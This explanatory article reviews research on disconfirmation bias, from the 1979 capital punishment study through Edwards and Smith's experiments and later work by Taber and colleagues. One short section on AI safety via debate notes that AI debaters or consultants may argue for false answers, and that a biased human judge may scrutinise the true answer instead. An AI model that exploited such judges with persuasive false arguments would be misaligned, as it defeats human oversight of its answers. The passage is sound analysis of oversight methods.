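# Disconfirmation Bias: Why People Scrutinise Arguments They Dislike More Than Arguments They Like

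## What is disconfirmation bias?

Disconfirmation bias is the tendency to scrutinise an argument for longer, and to try harder to refute it, when its conclusion conflicts with what the reader already believes than when it agrees. Psychologists and political scientists have studied it mostly with contested public questions such as capital punishment, abortion and gun control, because large groups of people hold opposite views on these and an experimenter can give both groups the same text.

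The psychologists Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, used very short arguments, each with one premise and one conclusion. In one argument, the death penalty should be abolished because courts may sentence innocent people to death, and in another, it should be kept because an executed person will never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith wrote both arguments to be moderately strong and open to some objection other than dislike of the conclusion.

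Suppose a reader wants to abolish the death penalty. When she reads that courts make mistakes and may execute innocent people, she agrees and reads on. She doesn't ask how often appeals catch wrongful convictions, or whether the argument counts equally against life imprisonment, since an innocent prisoner can die in a cell too. When she reads that execution prevents murderers from killing again, she stops to look for objections. She thinks that a murderer serving life without parole is hardly a danger to the public either, and that many murderers would never have killed a second time.

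A reader who supports the death penalty does the reverse. He accepts the point about repeat crimes as common sense, and it does not occur to him that a life sentence might also prevent them. But he objects to the point about innocent people, because there are appeals and DNA tests, and because society tolerates other things that kill innocent people every year, such as driving. Both readers may be raising good objections. The bias is in where they look for them, since either reader could have thought of any objection the other raised.

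In this literature, a prior belief is what a person thinks about an issue before reading an argument about it. An argument is congenial to a reader if its conclusion agrees with that belief and uncongenial if it conflicts, so the same argument can be congenial to one reader and uncongenial to another. People show disconfirmation bias when they spend more time on uncongenial arguments and try harder to refute them than they do with congenial arguments of equal quality. A reader who tries equally hard to refute every argument does not have the bias, and neither does one who accepts every argument without scrutiny. An observer can't detect the bias from one person's response to one argument, because a harsh response to a bad argument is good judgement. "Bias" here means a tendency, which is not necessarily a mistake, and Edwards and Smith thought this one partly defensible.

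### Effects that resemble it

The most closely related concept is the prior belief effect, the tendency to rate congenial arguments as stronger than uncongenial ones. It concerns the rating itself, whereas disconfirmation bias concerns how people examine an argument before they rate it. If the abolitionist gives the argument about innocent people six out of seven for strength and the argument about repeat crimes two, that is the prior belief effect. Edwards and Smith told their participants to judge strength as "the extent to which the conclusion follows from the premise" and to leave aside whether they thought the conclusion true. In principle, then, an opponent of the death penalty could give an argument for it a high mark.

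In Edwards and Smith's account, readers rate arguments unevenly because they scrutinise them unevenly, finding objections only to the argument they dislike and rating it lower as a result. But ratings could differ for other reasons. Someone who opposes the death penalty probably remembers mostly reasons against it. Those reasons will lower her rating of an argument for the death penalty and raise her rating of one against it, even if she gives both the same attention. Unequal ratings are therefore not enough to establish unequal scrutiny.

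Confirmation bias in search operates earlier than disconfirmation bias, when people choose what to read. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) let each student open eight of sixteen arguments about gun control or affirmative action on a computer screen. Before opening an argument, students saw only its source, such as the Republican Party, and they knew which side each source took. A supporter of gun control who mostly opens arguments from gun-control groups shows confirmation bias in search. She shows disconfirmation bias only when she reads an argument she dislikes and scrutinises it more than she would one she likes.

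Some authors use "confirmation bias" more broadly. For Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, it covers both seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, which would make disconfirmation bias one variety of confirmation bias. The two terms are compatible on Nickerson's account because a person who tries to refute someone else's hypothesis is trying to confirm her own belief that it is false. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, instead divide partisan bias by stage into selective exposure to information, selective memory for it and selective evaluation of it. Disconfirmation bias is a form of selective evaluation.

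Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, alongside any wish to be accurate. Edwards and Smith describe an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that is a fairly clean example. Participants read arguments linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which they learned only women get. Women judged the arguments weaker than men did. Presumably few of the women knew much about the link beforehand, so they had no settled belief to defend, but they had a reason to hope the conclusion was false.

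In this case, a wish affects reasoning without a prior belief. Conversely, a person could conceivably check an argument harder merely because its conclusion seems improbable to her, even if she has no wish either way. Motivated reasoning is thus one possible cause of disconfirmation bias. Edwards and Smith's model of the bias has no explicit motivational part, and they called the role of motivation an open question.

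Attitude polarisation occurs when opposed groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. If the abolitionist and the supporter both read the two death-penalty arguments, and each came away surer than before, their attitudes would have polarised. Polarisation is a change in what people think of the death penalty itself, rather than of an argument about it. Edwards and Smith treat it as a logical consequence of the prior belief effect. That seems too strong because, as the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) point out, a person can think poorly of a piece of evidence and still shift towards the view it supports. Researchers disagree about how often polarisation occurs, and Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call it real but infrequent.

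Edwards and Smith distinguish disconfirmation bias from belief bias, a similar-sounding effect from the study of formal logic. In experiments on belief bias, people judge whether the conclusion of a deductive argument, often a syllogism, follows necessarily from its premises. An example is "All judges are adults; some adults are vegetarians; therefore some judges are vegetarians." The conclusion is very likely true, and many people would accept the argument, but it is invalid because the vegetarian adults might all have other jobs. The flaw is much easier to see in an argument of the same form with an absurd conclusion, such as "All squares are shapes; some shapes are round; therefore some squares are round."

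Edwards and Smith give two reasons for distinguishing disconfirmation bias from the prior belief effect. First, the tasks differ. A syllogism is either valid or invalid, while their participants rated how strongly a premise supports a conclusion, which is a matter of degree. Second, most models of deductive reasoning in 1996 attributed belief bias to a shallow shortcut that people use when a problem is too hard for them. The death-penalty arguments are easy to follow, yet prior beliefs still affected the ratings. This suggested to Edwards and Smith that the effect is part of ordinary judgement, not a sign of judgement breaking down.

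### The capital punishment experiment of 1979

Francis Bacon wrote in 1620, in a passage that Nickerson quotes, that the mind either neglects the instances against an opinion it has adopted or "by some distinction sets aside and rejects" them. Edwards and Smith started from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, that tested what happens when two opposed camps examine the same mixed evidence.

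They first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking whether the students favoured capital punishment, whether it deterred murder, and whether the relevant research supported their view. They then picked 48 students whose three answers were consistent with one another and showed a strong opinion, half in favour of capital punishment and half against it.

Each student then read about two studies, both invented by Lord and colleagues, of whether the death penalty deters murder. One result supported deterrence and the other counted against it. One study compared murder rates before and after the death penalty was introduced, and the other compared states with and without it. Lord and colleagues varied the order of the results and the order of the methods, so that each method supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others. A general preference for one method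 therefore could not explain why the two camps disagreed about which study was better.

Guess and Coppock, who reran the experiment with updated materials, describe its procedure. Each student first got a card with only the result of one study and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their views of capital punishment and its deterrent effect. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. Next, the student rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining these ratings, and rated the change in their views again. The student then repeated these steps with the other study.

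In Guess and Coppock's version of the comparison between states, a table lists murder rates for ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. In eight of the ten pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher rate. Critics object that a different choice of states might have produced the opposite result. The researchers reply that they tried a different set and the state with the death penalty had the higher rate in seven of ten comparisons. A reader satisfied with the result could stop at the table, while a determined one could still object that neighbouring states differ in much besides their laws.

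The average ratings in the 1979 experiment, on the same scale from −8 to 8, were as follows.

| | Supporters of capital punishment (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study for deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| How well done: study for deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters rated the congenial study 3.2 points more convincing than the uncongenial one, and opponents rated theirs 2.2 points more convincing. Both gaps were statistically significant. This is the prior belief effect, which Lord and colleagues called "biased assimilation". Opponents rated the congenial study at about zero, the middle of the scale, so most of their bias came from marking down the uncongenial one.

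After reading a card that gave only a study's result, students on both sides of the capital punishment debate reported moving with the evidence. The result for deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards capital punishment, and the result against it moved them 0.7 and 0.9 points away. Once they had also read the study's methods and the criticisms of it, opponents reported that the study for deterrence had left them 0.9 points more hostile to capital punishment, and supporters reported that the study against it had left them 0.7 points more favourable. The students seem to have found a result easier to resist when they had details of the study to criticise. Over both studies together, supporters reported moving 1.5 points towards capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points away from it. The dispute over polarisation arises partly because these figures are the students'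 own accounts of how their views changed.

In 1979, Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept confirming evidence at face value but evaluate disconfirming evidence critically, which is the core idea of disconfirmation bias. This was still largely an inference, because the ratings they collected could also be explained by people remembering more reasons for their own side. Edwards and Smith also criticised the procedure. Lord and colleagues gave participants ready-made criticisms and rebuttals, whereas in everyday argument people have to come up with their own, and this may have prompted some participants to object when they otherwise wouldn't have. The study also covered only one issue, and every participant held a strong view on it. Edwards and Smith therefore left out the criticisms, used seven issues, and recorded reading times and written objections directly. On most of the issues,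 their participants spent longer on the argument that went against their views.

### Debate between AI systems

The same asymmetry bears on a proposal for supervising AI systems that may know more than the people in charge of them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question while a human judge decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who could not check an answer alone can still follow a dispute in which each side gains by exposing the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, true or false, and the judge hears no opponent. When a question has one right answer, one of the two debaters always argues for a false answer, whereas a consultant does so only when it has the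 false side. In both setups, the judge has to catch the false argument. A judge who already believes the false answer will find the argument for it congenial and, in a debate, will also find the argument for the true answer uncongenial. If such judges read as Edwards and Smith's participants did, they will spend most of their effort checking the true answer.

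## How was the bias first measured, and what was found?

To test Lord and colleagues' suggestion about uneven scrutiny, Edwards and Smith first had to define scrutiny in a way they could measure. They proposed that a person scrutinises an argument by searching her memory for objections to it. An experimenter can record how long the search takes and have the person write down the objections she finds.

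### The model

Their model has four assumptions.

1. Anyone who reads an argument automatically remembers some things that bear on it, including what she already believes about the issue.
2. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, she goes on to search her memory deliberately for material that undermines it. If the argument agrees with them, she doesn't.
3. The search can turn up beliefs and arguments that count directly against the premise or against the conclusion.
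4. She weighs whatever she has found together with her other thoughts about the argument, some of which may be unbiased, and rates its strength accordingly.

When an opponent of the death penalty reads the argument about repeat crimes, she automatically remembers her position. Because the argument conflicts with it, she keeps searching until she finds an objection, and she rates the argument weak. The argument about innocent people also reminds her of her position, but she has no reason to search further, so she rates it strong. On this model, her ratings can be lopsided even if she weighs her thoughts fairly at the last step, because she has collected objections to only one of the arguments.

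Three predictions follow. Readers should take longer over arguments they disagree with, because a deliberate search takes time. They should also report more thoughts about those arguments, because the search adds to their automatic thoughts. Most of the thoughts they report should favour their own side whichever argument they are reading, since the automatic thoughts mostly reflect their existing beliefs and the deliberate ones are objections to the other side.

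### Two rival accounts

The simplest alternative, which Edwards and Smith call differential storage, is that people remember mostly reasons for their own side. On this account, people search memory equally hard for every argument, but their ratings differ because the searches bring back different material. Their thoughts should then favour their own side, as in the disconfirmation model, but they should have as many thoughts about congenial arguments as about uncongenial ones. Edwards and Smith thought it unclear what the account implies about reading time.

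The other rival comes from Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of research on how people's wishes affect their thinking. As Edwards and Smith read her, people always search memory for support for the conclusion they prefer. A supporter of the death penalty would look for reasons to think that it deters murder, whether he had just read an argument for deterrence or one against it. So he should spend as long and come up with as many thoughts in either case.

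All three accounts predict that readers' thoughts will favour their own side, so the useful evidence for choosing between them is how long people read and how many thoughts they have in total.

Kunda was less committed than this reading suggests. In what she called the strongest form of her account, a wish only determines what question people ask themselves ("Is my desired conclusion true?"), and ordinary habits of thought determine how they answer it. She left open whether this form was correct. She wrote that motivation might also lead to "more intense searches" for favourable evidence, and that a wish might make people think for a longer or shorter time depending on the circumstances. She also cited an experiment of her own, with B. R. Sherman, in which readers gave detailed and critical scrutiny to the implausible claim that caffeine may be good for one's health. Extra time spent on arguments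 people dislike would therefore count against only the strongest form of her account.

### The Michigan experiment

Edwards and Smith first had 112 undergraduates at the University of Michigan fill in a questionnaire as a survey of student opinion. It had 45 statements on political, ethical, social and academic matters. Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they felt and how much they knew about it from 1 to 4. Edwards and Smith then picked seven issues on which the students had split about evenly. Supporters and opponents claimed about the same amount of knowledge on all of these except the death sentence for murderers under 16.

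Four to six weeks later, 54 of these students came to the laboratory. The delay makes it unlikely that they were trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. Each student read 14 arguments in random order, one for each side of each issue. The premise appeared on one screen and the conclusion on the next. The computer timed both screens, and students moved on when they were ready. The whole argument then reappeared with a scale from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong) and stayed on screen until the student rated it. So that nobody would feel rushed, the experimenter falsely told the students that the others in the room were reading different arguments.

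This comparison depends on the two sides having equally good arguments. Across all the students, arguments on the two sides had average strength ratings of 3.53 and 3.57, and average reading times of 12.4 and 11.8 seconds. Students were split about evenly on each issue, so their biases should roughly cancel out, which makes these averages decent evidence that the arguments were well matched.

After rating all 14 arguments, students did a thought-listing task. Each received a seven-page packet with one conclusion at the top of each page, such as that the death penalty should be abolished, but without the premise. Students had three minutes per conclusion to write down the thoughts that came to mind. Coders who did not know what the students believed then sorted each thought as supporting the conclusion, refuting it or ambiguous, and two coders working separately agreed almost every time. They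 recorded only which side a thought was on, not whether it was a good objection.

For each issue, Edwards and Smith counted a student as having a prior belief only if she had answered 1, 2, 6 or 7 on the questionnaire. This left roughly 30 of the 54 students in a typical test. The table gives a p-value for each comparison, meaning the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if there were no real difference. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

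| Issue | Uncongenial argument rated weaker | Read for longer | More thoughts about uncongenial conclusion | More objections to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the death penalty | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| Hitting a child | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| Hiring quotas for minorities | under 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| Parental consent for abortion | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
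| Adoption by gay and lesbian couples | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| Death sentence for murderers under 16 | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Random blood-alcohol checks on drivers | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |

On the first five issues, students rated the argument against their view about half as strong as the one supporting it. This is a large effect, considering that their instructions were to set aside their opinion of the conclusion.

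Reading times fit the disconfirmation model fairly well. Students spent longer on the uncongenial argument on all seven issues, and significantly longer on five. Edwards and Smith tested each issue separately because a student could have a strong belief on one and none on another, but running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.007. Four of the five results remain significant at that threshold, but the one for hiring quotas does not. The shared direction of all seven differences is also some evidence for the model. If chance alone had decided each direction, all seven would point this way about once in 128 experiments, though the results are not fully independent because the same students answered on every issue.

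The number of thoughts is weaker evidence. Students listed significantly more thoughts about the conclusion they disagreed with on only three issues, and only abortion remains significant after the correction. On the death sentence for minors and on blood-alcohol checks, they listed slightly fewer. This is a problem for the model because the total number of thoughts is one of the two measures that can distinguish it from its rivals. The results in the right-hand column of the table look much stronger, but they don't distinguish the model in this way, because people who mostly remember their own side's reasons would also write objections to a conclusion they reject.

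In their thought lists, students also seem to have put more effort into attacking conclusions they rejected than into defending those they accepted. Those who disagreed with a conclusion usually wrote far more objections than supporting points, on some issues more than three times as many. Those who agreed tended to write more supporting points than objections, but by a much smaller margin.

#### The two issues where nothing appeared

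Edwards and Smith suggested that students were less familiar with the death sentence for minors and blood-alcohol checks than with issues such as abortion, and therefore cared less about refuting the other side. The questionnaire results partly support this. The two issues had the lowest average for knowledge, 2.48 out of 4 each, and were among the three lowest for strength of feeling, at 3.02 and 2.92. But gay and lesbian adoption scored 2.50 for knowledge and the death penalty scored 2.92 for feeling, and both produced large effects. Perhaps the bias disappears only when an issue scores low on both measures, but two issues are too few to tell.

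Students' opinions on these less discussed questions may also have changed in the weeks between the questionnaire and the experiment. Edwards and Smith relied on the earlier answers and did not ask again on the day, so some of the arguments they classed as uncongenial may no longer have been so.

On the two issues where students did not rate the uncongenial argument lower, they also did not spend significantly longer on it or write more objections. We would expect this if uneven scrutiny causes uneven ratings, but also if both depend on how much people care about an issue and neither causes the other.

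#### Students with moderate views

To see whether the effect extends beyond people with strong opinions, Edwards and Smith added back the students they had left out and correlated each student's reported belief with their rating of each argument's strength. The more a student agreed with a position, the stronger they rated the argument for it and the weaker they rated the argument against it. This held for all 14 arguments, and the correlations were significant for the ten arguments on the five issues that had shown an effect. Among moderate students alone, all 14 correlations were still in the same direction, although only four were significant. The prior belief effect thus seems to be a matter of degree and not limited to people with extreme views.

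The matching analysis of reading times is hard to use. Edwards and Smith report that nine of the 14 correlations were in the predicted direction and that five were significant. But according to the signs in their table, students who agreed more with a position spent longer on the argument for it and less time on the argument against it, which is the opposite of the prediction. The signs are probably a mistake, because the comparison among students with strong beliefs went in the predicted direction. Even so, the claim about reading time rests on students with strong beliefs.

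#### Repeated objections

While scoring the lists, Edwards and Smith noticed that some students had made the same point twice, although the instructions had asked for different thoughts. For example, one student who rejected the conclusion that gay and lesbian couples should not adopt wrote that such couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, then listed separately that they can provide as much monitoring and financial support.

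To count repeated arguments, Edwards and Smith had one pair of judges draw up categories of argument and another pair assign every thought to a category. They reported that students repeated themselves more when they disliked the conclusion on three issues: hitting a child, abortion and adoption. They called these differences significant, but the p-values were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.06. This evidence was only suggestive, and following it up became one of the aims of their next experiment.

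### The Brown experiment

The other aim was to find out what emotion contributes to the bias. Two people can both strongly oppose the death penalty while only one of them is upset by arguments for it. It was not possible to tell from the Michigan students' answers whether this difference matters, because those who said they felt strongly about an issue generally also said they knew a lot about it. People's estimates of their own knowledge are also unreliable.

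Edwards and Smith gave 212 undergraduates at Brown University a 14-question factual test on matters such as whether the death penalty deters murder, what it costs compared with life imprisonment, and whether violent criminals can reform. They kept only students whose scores were within one standard deviation of the average, which excluded both experts and people who knew almost nothing. They then invited those who clearly supported or opposed the death penalty, and 85 took part about two months after the test. The students also reported how much emotion went with their belief, from −3 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal), and Edwards and Smith split them at the median into a low-conviction group, averaging −2.03, and a high-conviction group, averaging 2.20. Conviction was not correlated with how extreme a student's belief was, so a difference between the groups was unlikely to come from one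 of them holding more extreme views.

Every student read the same argument on paper, rated its strength and did the thought-listing task. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty served as each other's comparison, since the argument fit one group's view and went against the other's. Edwards and Smith call the argument "the anti-death-penalty argument" from the Michigan experiment. But in that experiment "anti" meant against abolition, so they probably used the argument that an executed person will never commit another crime.

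If a study used only one argument, a camp that judged every argument more harshly could seem biased against that one. Edwards and Smith checked for this in the Michigan data, where everyone had rated arguments for both sides. On the death penalty, neither camp was harsher overall, and neither read more slowly.

The statistics in the Brown experiment cover 75 of the 85 students, and Edwards and Smith don't explain what happened to the other ten. Students for whom the argument was uncongenial again rated it much weaker. They also listed about 50% more thoughts, an average of 5.21 against 3.45 from students for whom it was congenial (p < 0.001). The difference in the number of thoughts had been patchy in Michigan, but it was clear in this larger sample on a single issue. This difference counts against differential storage and the strongest form of Kunda's account.

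Students who disliked the argument wrote mostly objections, about four each, while students who liked it wrote more supporting thoughts than objections. Edwards and Smith's averages for supporting and refuting thoughts do not add up to the totals they report, so the totals are safer to rely on than the exact split.

Conviction made a difference mainly when the argument was uncongenial. Students with high conviction wrote more objections to it and rated it weaker than students with low conviction did. When the argument was congenial, they wrote no more supporting points than students with low conviction. High conviction also seemed to widen the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments, but this effect only approached significance (p = 0.07).

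Repeated objections came overwhelmingly from students with strong convictions who were responding to an argument they disliked. Edwards and Smith offered two explanations. The first is that strong feeling may drive people to keep searching after they run out of new objections, so they return to old ones, perhaps because they judge how thoroughly they have refuted an argument by the number of objections they raise. Earlier work by Edwards suggested that attitudes based mainly on emotion have fewer distinct beliefs behind them, which would make people run out sooner. The second is that people who are upset may be too distracted to notice that they are repeating themselves. Edwards and Smith said they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

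The gap between 5.21 and 3.45 also overstates how many more separate objections people found, because a student who made the same objection twice added two to the count. Edwards and Smith advised researchers to be careful about what they infer from the number of thoughts in such lists. But they did not publish the totals with repeats removed, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain.

### What the reading times and thought lists measure

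The model concerns what happens in people's minds while they evaluate an argument, and neither measure records exactly that. In their discussion, Edwards and Smith write as though students had reported what they were thinking while evaluating each argument. In Michigan, however, students listed their thoughts after rating all 14 arguments, and in response to conclusions without premises. A student who saw "the death penalty should not be abolished" at the top of a page could write down everything she had against the death penalty. Some of this may have gone through her mind when she rated the argument about repeat crimes, and some may have occurred to her only when she had three minutes and 15 numbered lines to fill. The lists show that people can produce more objections to a conclusion they reject, but they are weaker evidence that people did so before giving their rating.

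Reading times do not have this problem, because the computer recorded them before each rating. But Edwards and Smith timed only the two screens on which the premise and then the conclusion appeared. When the rating scale came up, the whole argument was still in view, and students could study it for as long as they liked. The reading times therefore exclude any time students spent thinking of objections while choosing a rating. This omission could hide part of the bias or exaggerate it, depending on what students did in that period.

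They also added the times for the premise and the conclusion together, although separate times could have helped to show when scrutiny begins. A reader may recognise which side an argument is on from the premise alone, as with the one about innocent people, or only from the conclusion. If she slows down when she recognises an opponent's argument, this would support the idea that disagreement sets off the search.

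Taber and Lodge criticised Edwards and Smith's arguments, each with one premise and one conclusion, as "oversimplified". They suspected that such arguments arouse too little feeling to produce much bias, and took their own from real interest groups. Edwards and Smith's students showed a large effect on five issues even with this plain material, so if Taber and Lodge are right, the results understate the bias in political argument. But short arguments may also suit the model unusually well. A reader who wants to refute a two-sentence argument with no evidence has little to use except her memory. With a detailed study of murder rates, she could also question the choice of states or the number of years, which requires close reading as well as a search for what she already believes.

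### Justification and familiarity

Edwards and Smith considered two other explanations for their results. One is that people feel they owe more justification for rejecting an argument than for accepting it. This might lead them to read longer and write longer lists when they disagree, even if they make no special effort to refute the argument.

They replied that they had asked students how strong each argument was, not whether they accepted it, with instructions that stressed the difference. Students had also rated the arguments before the thought-listing task began, so they were unlikely to be preparing a defence of their ratings while they read. This is a good answer for the ratings and reading times, but a much weaker one for the thought lists. By then students were writing about conclusions they accepted or rejected, and the sense that disagreement needs reasons could have affected how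 much they wrote. This could explain the difference between 5.21 and 3.45 thoughts, but not the Michigan reading times.

The other explanation is familiarity. People mostly hear arguments for their own side, from friends and from the sources they choose, and familiar material is quicker to read. Students might then have spent longer on uncongenial arguments only because these were newer to them. Edwards and Smith gave three replies:

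- Nobody had measured how familiar the arguments were, so the idea that congenial ones were more familiar is speculation.
- They had taken precautions by choosing arguments that were easy to understand and familiar to students, and by making sure, in the Brown experiment, that supporters and opponents knew about equally much.
- Students who read for longer also listed more thoughts, which suggests that the extra time went on thinking up objections.

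Edwards and Smith did not measure how familiar students were with the arguments, so they could neither confirm familiarity as an explanation nor rule it out. The factual test at Brown does not help with reading times, which they recorded only in Michigan. It also measured how much students knew, and a student with an average score can have heard one side's arguments many times and the other's rarely. The link between reading time and number of thoughts would be better evidence against familiarity, but they do not give the size of the correlation, and a person might also have more to say about a claim because it was new to her.

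They also replied to both explanations that the differences in reading time and ratings in the Brown experiment were greatest among students with strong conviction, which points to emotion as part of the cause. But those students read on paper and nobody timed them, so the experiment has no reading times. The evidence for ratings is an interaction with a p-value of 0.07. The finding that students with strong conviction wrote more objections to the uncongenial argument does hold up, but even this does not clearly rule out familiarity, because people who feel strongly about the death penalty have probably spent more time among others who agree with them.

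Familiarity could therefore still explain the reading times. A fairly simple experiment could test this by having students rate how familiar each argument was and then comparing their reading times, or by using arguments that were new to both sides.

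## Has the effect held up, and how large is it?

When Edwards and Smith's students disliked an argument, they rated it as weaker, spent longer reading it and wrote more objections to its conclusion. Many later researchers have asked people to rate arguments, but few have recorded reading times and objections, which measure scrutiny more directly.

### Arguments from real interest groups

Taber and Lodge measured all three in two experiments at Stony Brook University in New York, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses. Democrats outnumbered Republicans 64 to 34 in the first experiment and 61 to 21 in the second.

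Each student answered six questions about where they stood on gun control or affirmative action and four about how strongly they felt. Taber and Lodge kept the two scores separate because a person can hold an extreme position without caring much about it. The correlation between the two scores was never above 0.20. Students also took a 17-question test of political knowledge, including one question on what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto.

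The arguments came from the Republican and Democratic platforms and from publications of groups such as the National Rifle Association and the civil rights organisation NAACP. Taber and Lodge edited them to similar length and reading difficulty and first tested them on other students. Across all their samples, the eight arguments on each issue had statistically equivalent average ratings, so neither side's arguments were noticeably better.

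Students read four arguments for their issue and four against it, one at a time in random order, and rated the strength of each from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to "set their feelings aside" and be as objective as possible. They also told the students that they would have to explain the controversy to other students afterwards, which gave them a practical reason to understand both sides.

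#### Ratings

For each student, Taber and Lodge added up the ratings of the four arguments in favour, subtracted the ratings of the four against, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They estimated how much higher this score was for a student completely in favour of the policy than for one completely opposed. If students had put their opinions aside, the difference would have been about zero. The table gives the estimates, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

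| | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest attitudes | Strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, experiment 1 | 0.42* | −0.23 | 0.67* | 0.08 | 0.65* |
| Gun control, experiment 1 | 0.47* | 0.69* | 0.63* | 0.48* | 0.54* |
| Affirmative action, experiment 2 | 0.38* | 0.26 | 0.51* | 0.05 | 0.49* |
| Gun control, experiment 2 | 0.33* | 0.10 | 0.48* | 0.26 | 0.29* |

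The prior belief effect appeared on both issues in both experiments. If Taber and Lodge rescaled from the full range of possible scores, −400 to 400, an estimate of 0.4 means that a complete supporter and a complete opponent would differ by about 40 points out of 100 on each argument. Few students were at either extreme. Two students at 0.25 and 0.75 on the attitude scale would differ by about 20 points, which is still a lot for people who read the same text and were told to be fair.

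Taber and Lodge concluded that the effect is strongest among people who know most about politics and feel most strongly about the issue. On affirmative action, both experiments support this, since the least knowledgeable students and those with weak attitudes showed no significant bias. The gun control results support it less clearly. In the first experiment, every group was biased, and the least knowledgeable students had the highest estimate in the table. In the second, the difference between knowledgeable and less knowledgeable students was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and the difference between strong and weak attitudes wasn't significant. Each of these subgroups had only 17 to 24 students, so the estimates are rough.

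#### Reading time

A computer recorded how long each student took from opening an argument to rating it. This time includes the period Edwards and Smith's figures left out.

Taber and Lodge's students spent on average only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Students with more knowledge or stronger attitudes spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25% to 50%. The gap widened significantly with both knowledge (p = 0.002) and strength of attitude (p = 0.038). Students who knew little and had weak attitudes instead spent longer on the arguments they agreed with. Taber and Lodge suggested that these students lacked the motivation and the material to refute the other side.

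The test statistics imply that this analysis included only about 110 of the 262 students, probably those in the top or bottom third for both knowledge and strength of attitude. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about how long students with average knowledge and attitudes of average strength spent on each side.

Familiarity remains a possible explanation of the extra time, as it was for Edwards and Smith, because matching the arguments for length and difficulty does not make them equally new to both sides. It may even explain why the most knowledgeable students slowed down most, although they might be expected to have heard the other side's case before. When students chose arguments by source, in the task described in the first section, those with high knowledge took 70% to 75% of theirs from groups that shared their view. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for instance,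 opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the opposition. If they read this way outside the laboratory, they may know a great deal about politics and still find the other side's arguments unfamiliar.

In that task, Taber and Lodge also measured how long students spent reading the arguments they opened. Students again took about two seconds longer over uncongenial arguments, and those with high knowledge took more than five seconds longer. These times are useful because they don't depend on having to produce a rating. However, students chose which arguments to open, and those who opened an opponent's argument may have been unusually interested in it.

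#### Written objections

In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge had students list their thoughts about two arguments for the policy and two against. The students wrote about 2.5 thoughts per argument. They responded to whole arguments, whereas Edwards and Smith's Michigan students had seen only conclusions.

Students wrote more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about ones they agreed with (p = 0.045). Nearly all their thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with were hostile, while their thoughts about the others were mostly supportive (p = 0.002 for this pattern). The more knowledgeable students wrote more thoughts overall and showed the pattern more strongly, but the evidence that they differed from the rest is weak (p = 0.047).

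Some of the hostile thoughts only expressed dislike and raised no objection. Taber and Lodge sorted the thoughts into three kinds: new facts or arguments, comments on the source or the evidence, and plain expressions of feeling. Despite the instructions, a fair number of students simply wrote that they liked or disliked an argument or its conclusion. New facts and comments on the evidence are better signs of scrutiny, and Taber and Lodge report that these overwhelmingly favoured the student's own side.

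As in the earlier experiments, the students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, so the lists are again weak evidence that the objections lowered the ratings.

### The follow-up with eight issues

The earlier work covered only two issues, both prominent in national politics, so Taber, Damon Cann and Simona Kucsova ran another experiment for *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments* (2009). It covered eight national and local issues and presented the arguments in different formats.

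Taber, Cann and Kucsova report strong support for the disconfirmation hypothesis, again with a larger effect among people with more political knowledge and stronger attitudes. The format of the arguments made no difference. Plain arguments seem to trigger the bias about as well as richer ones, which somewhat weakens Taber and Lodge's criticism of Edwards and Smith's materials.

The result supports some of the three measures better than others. The 2009 paper defines disconfirmation bias as the tendency to "counter-argue or discount" information one disagrees with, which combines hostile thoughts and hostile ratings. A reader can discount an argument without arguing back, so support for this hypothesis does not confirm each measure separately. The safest interpretation is that the experiment replicates the prior belief effect and gives more general support to the idea that people resist arguments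 they dislike. The replication is not independent, because Taber worked on both studies.

### Does the laboratory exaggerate the bias?

The political scientist James Druckman objected in 2012 that experiments of this kind may overstate how much motivated reasoning goes on in ordinary politics. People reason more carefully when they want to be accurate, so an experiment that gives them little reason to care about accuracy will find more bias than there is in settings where they do care. A student who misjudges an argument about gun control in a laboratory loses nothing, but a school board member who misjudges an argument about her own school's budget may have to answer to parents.

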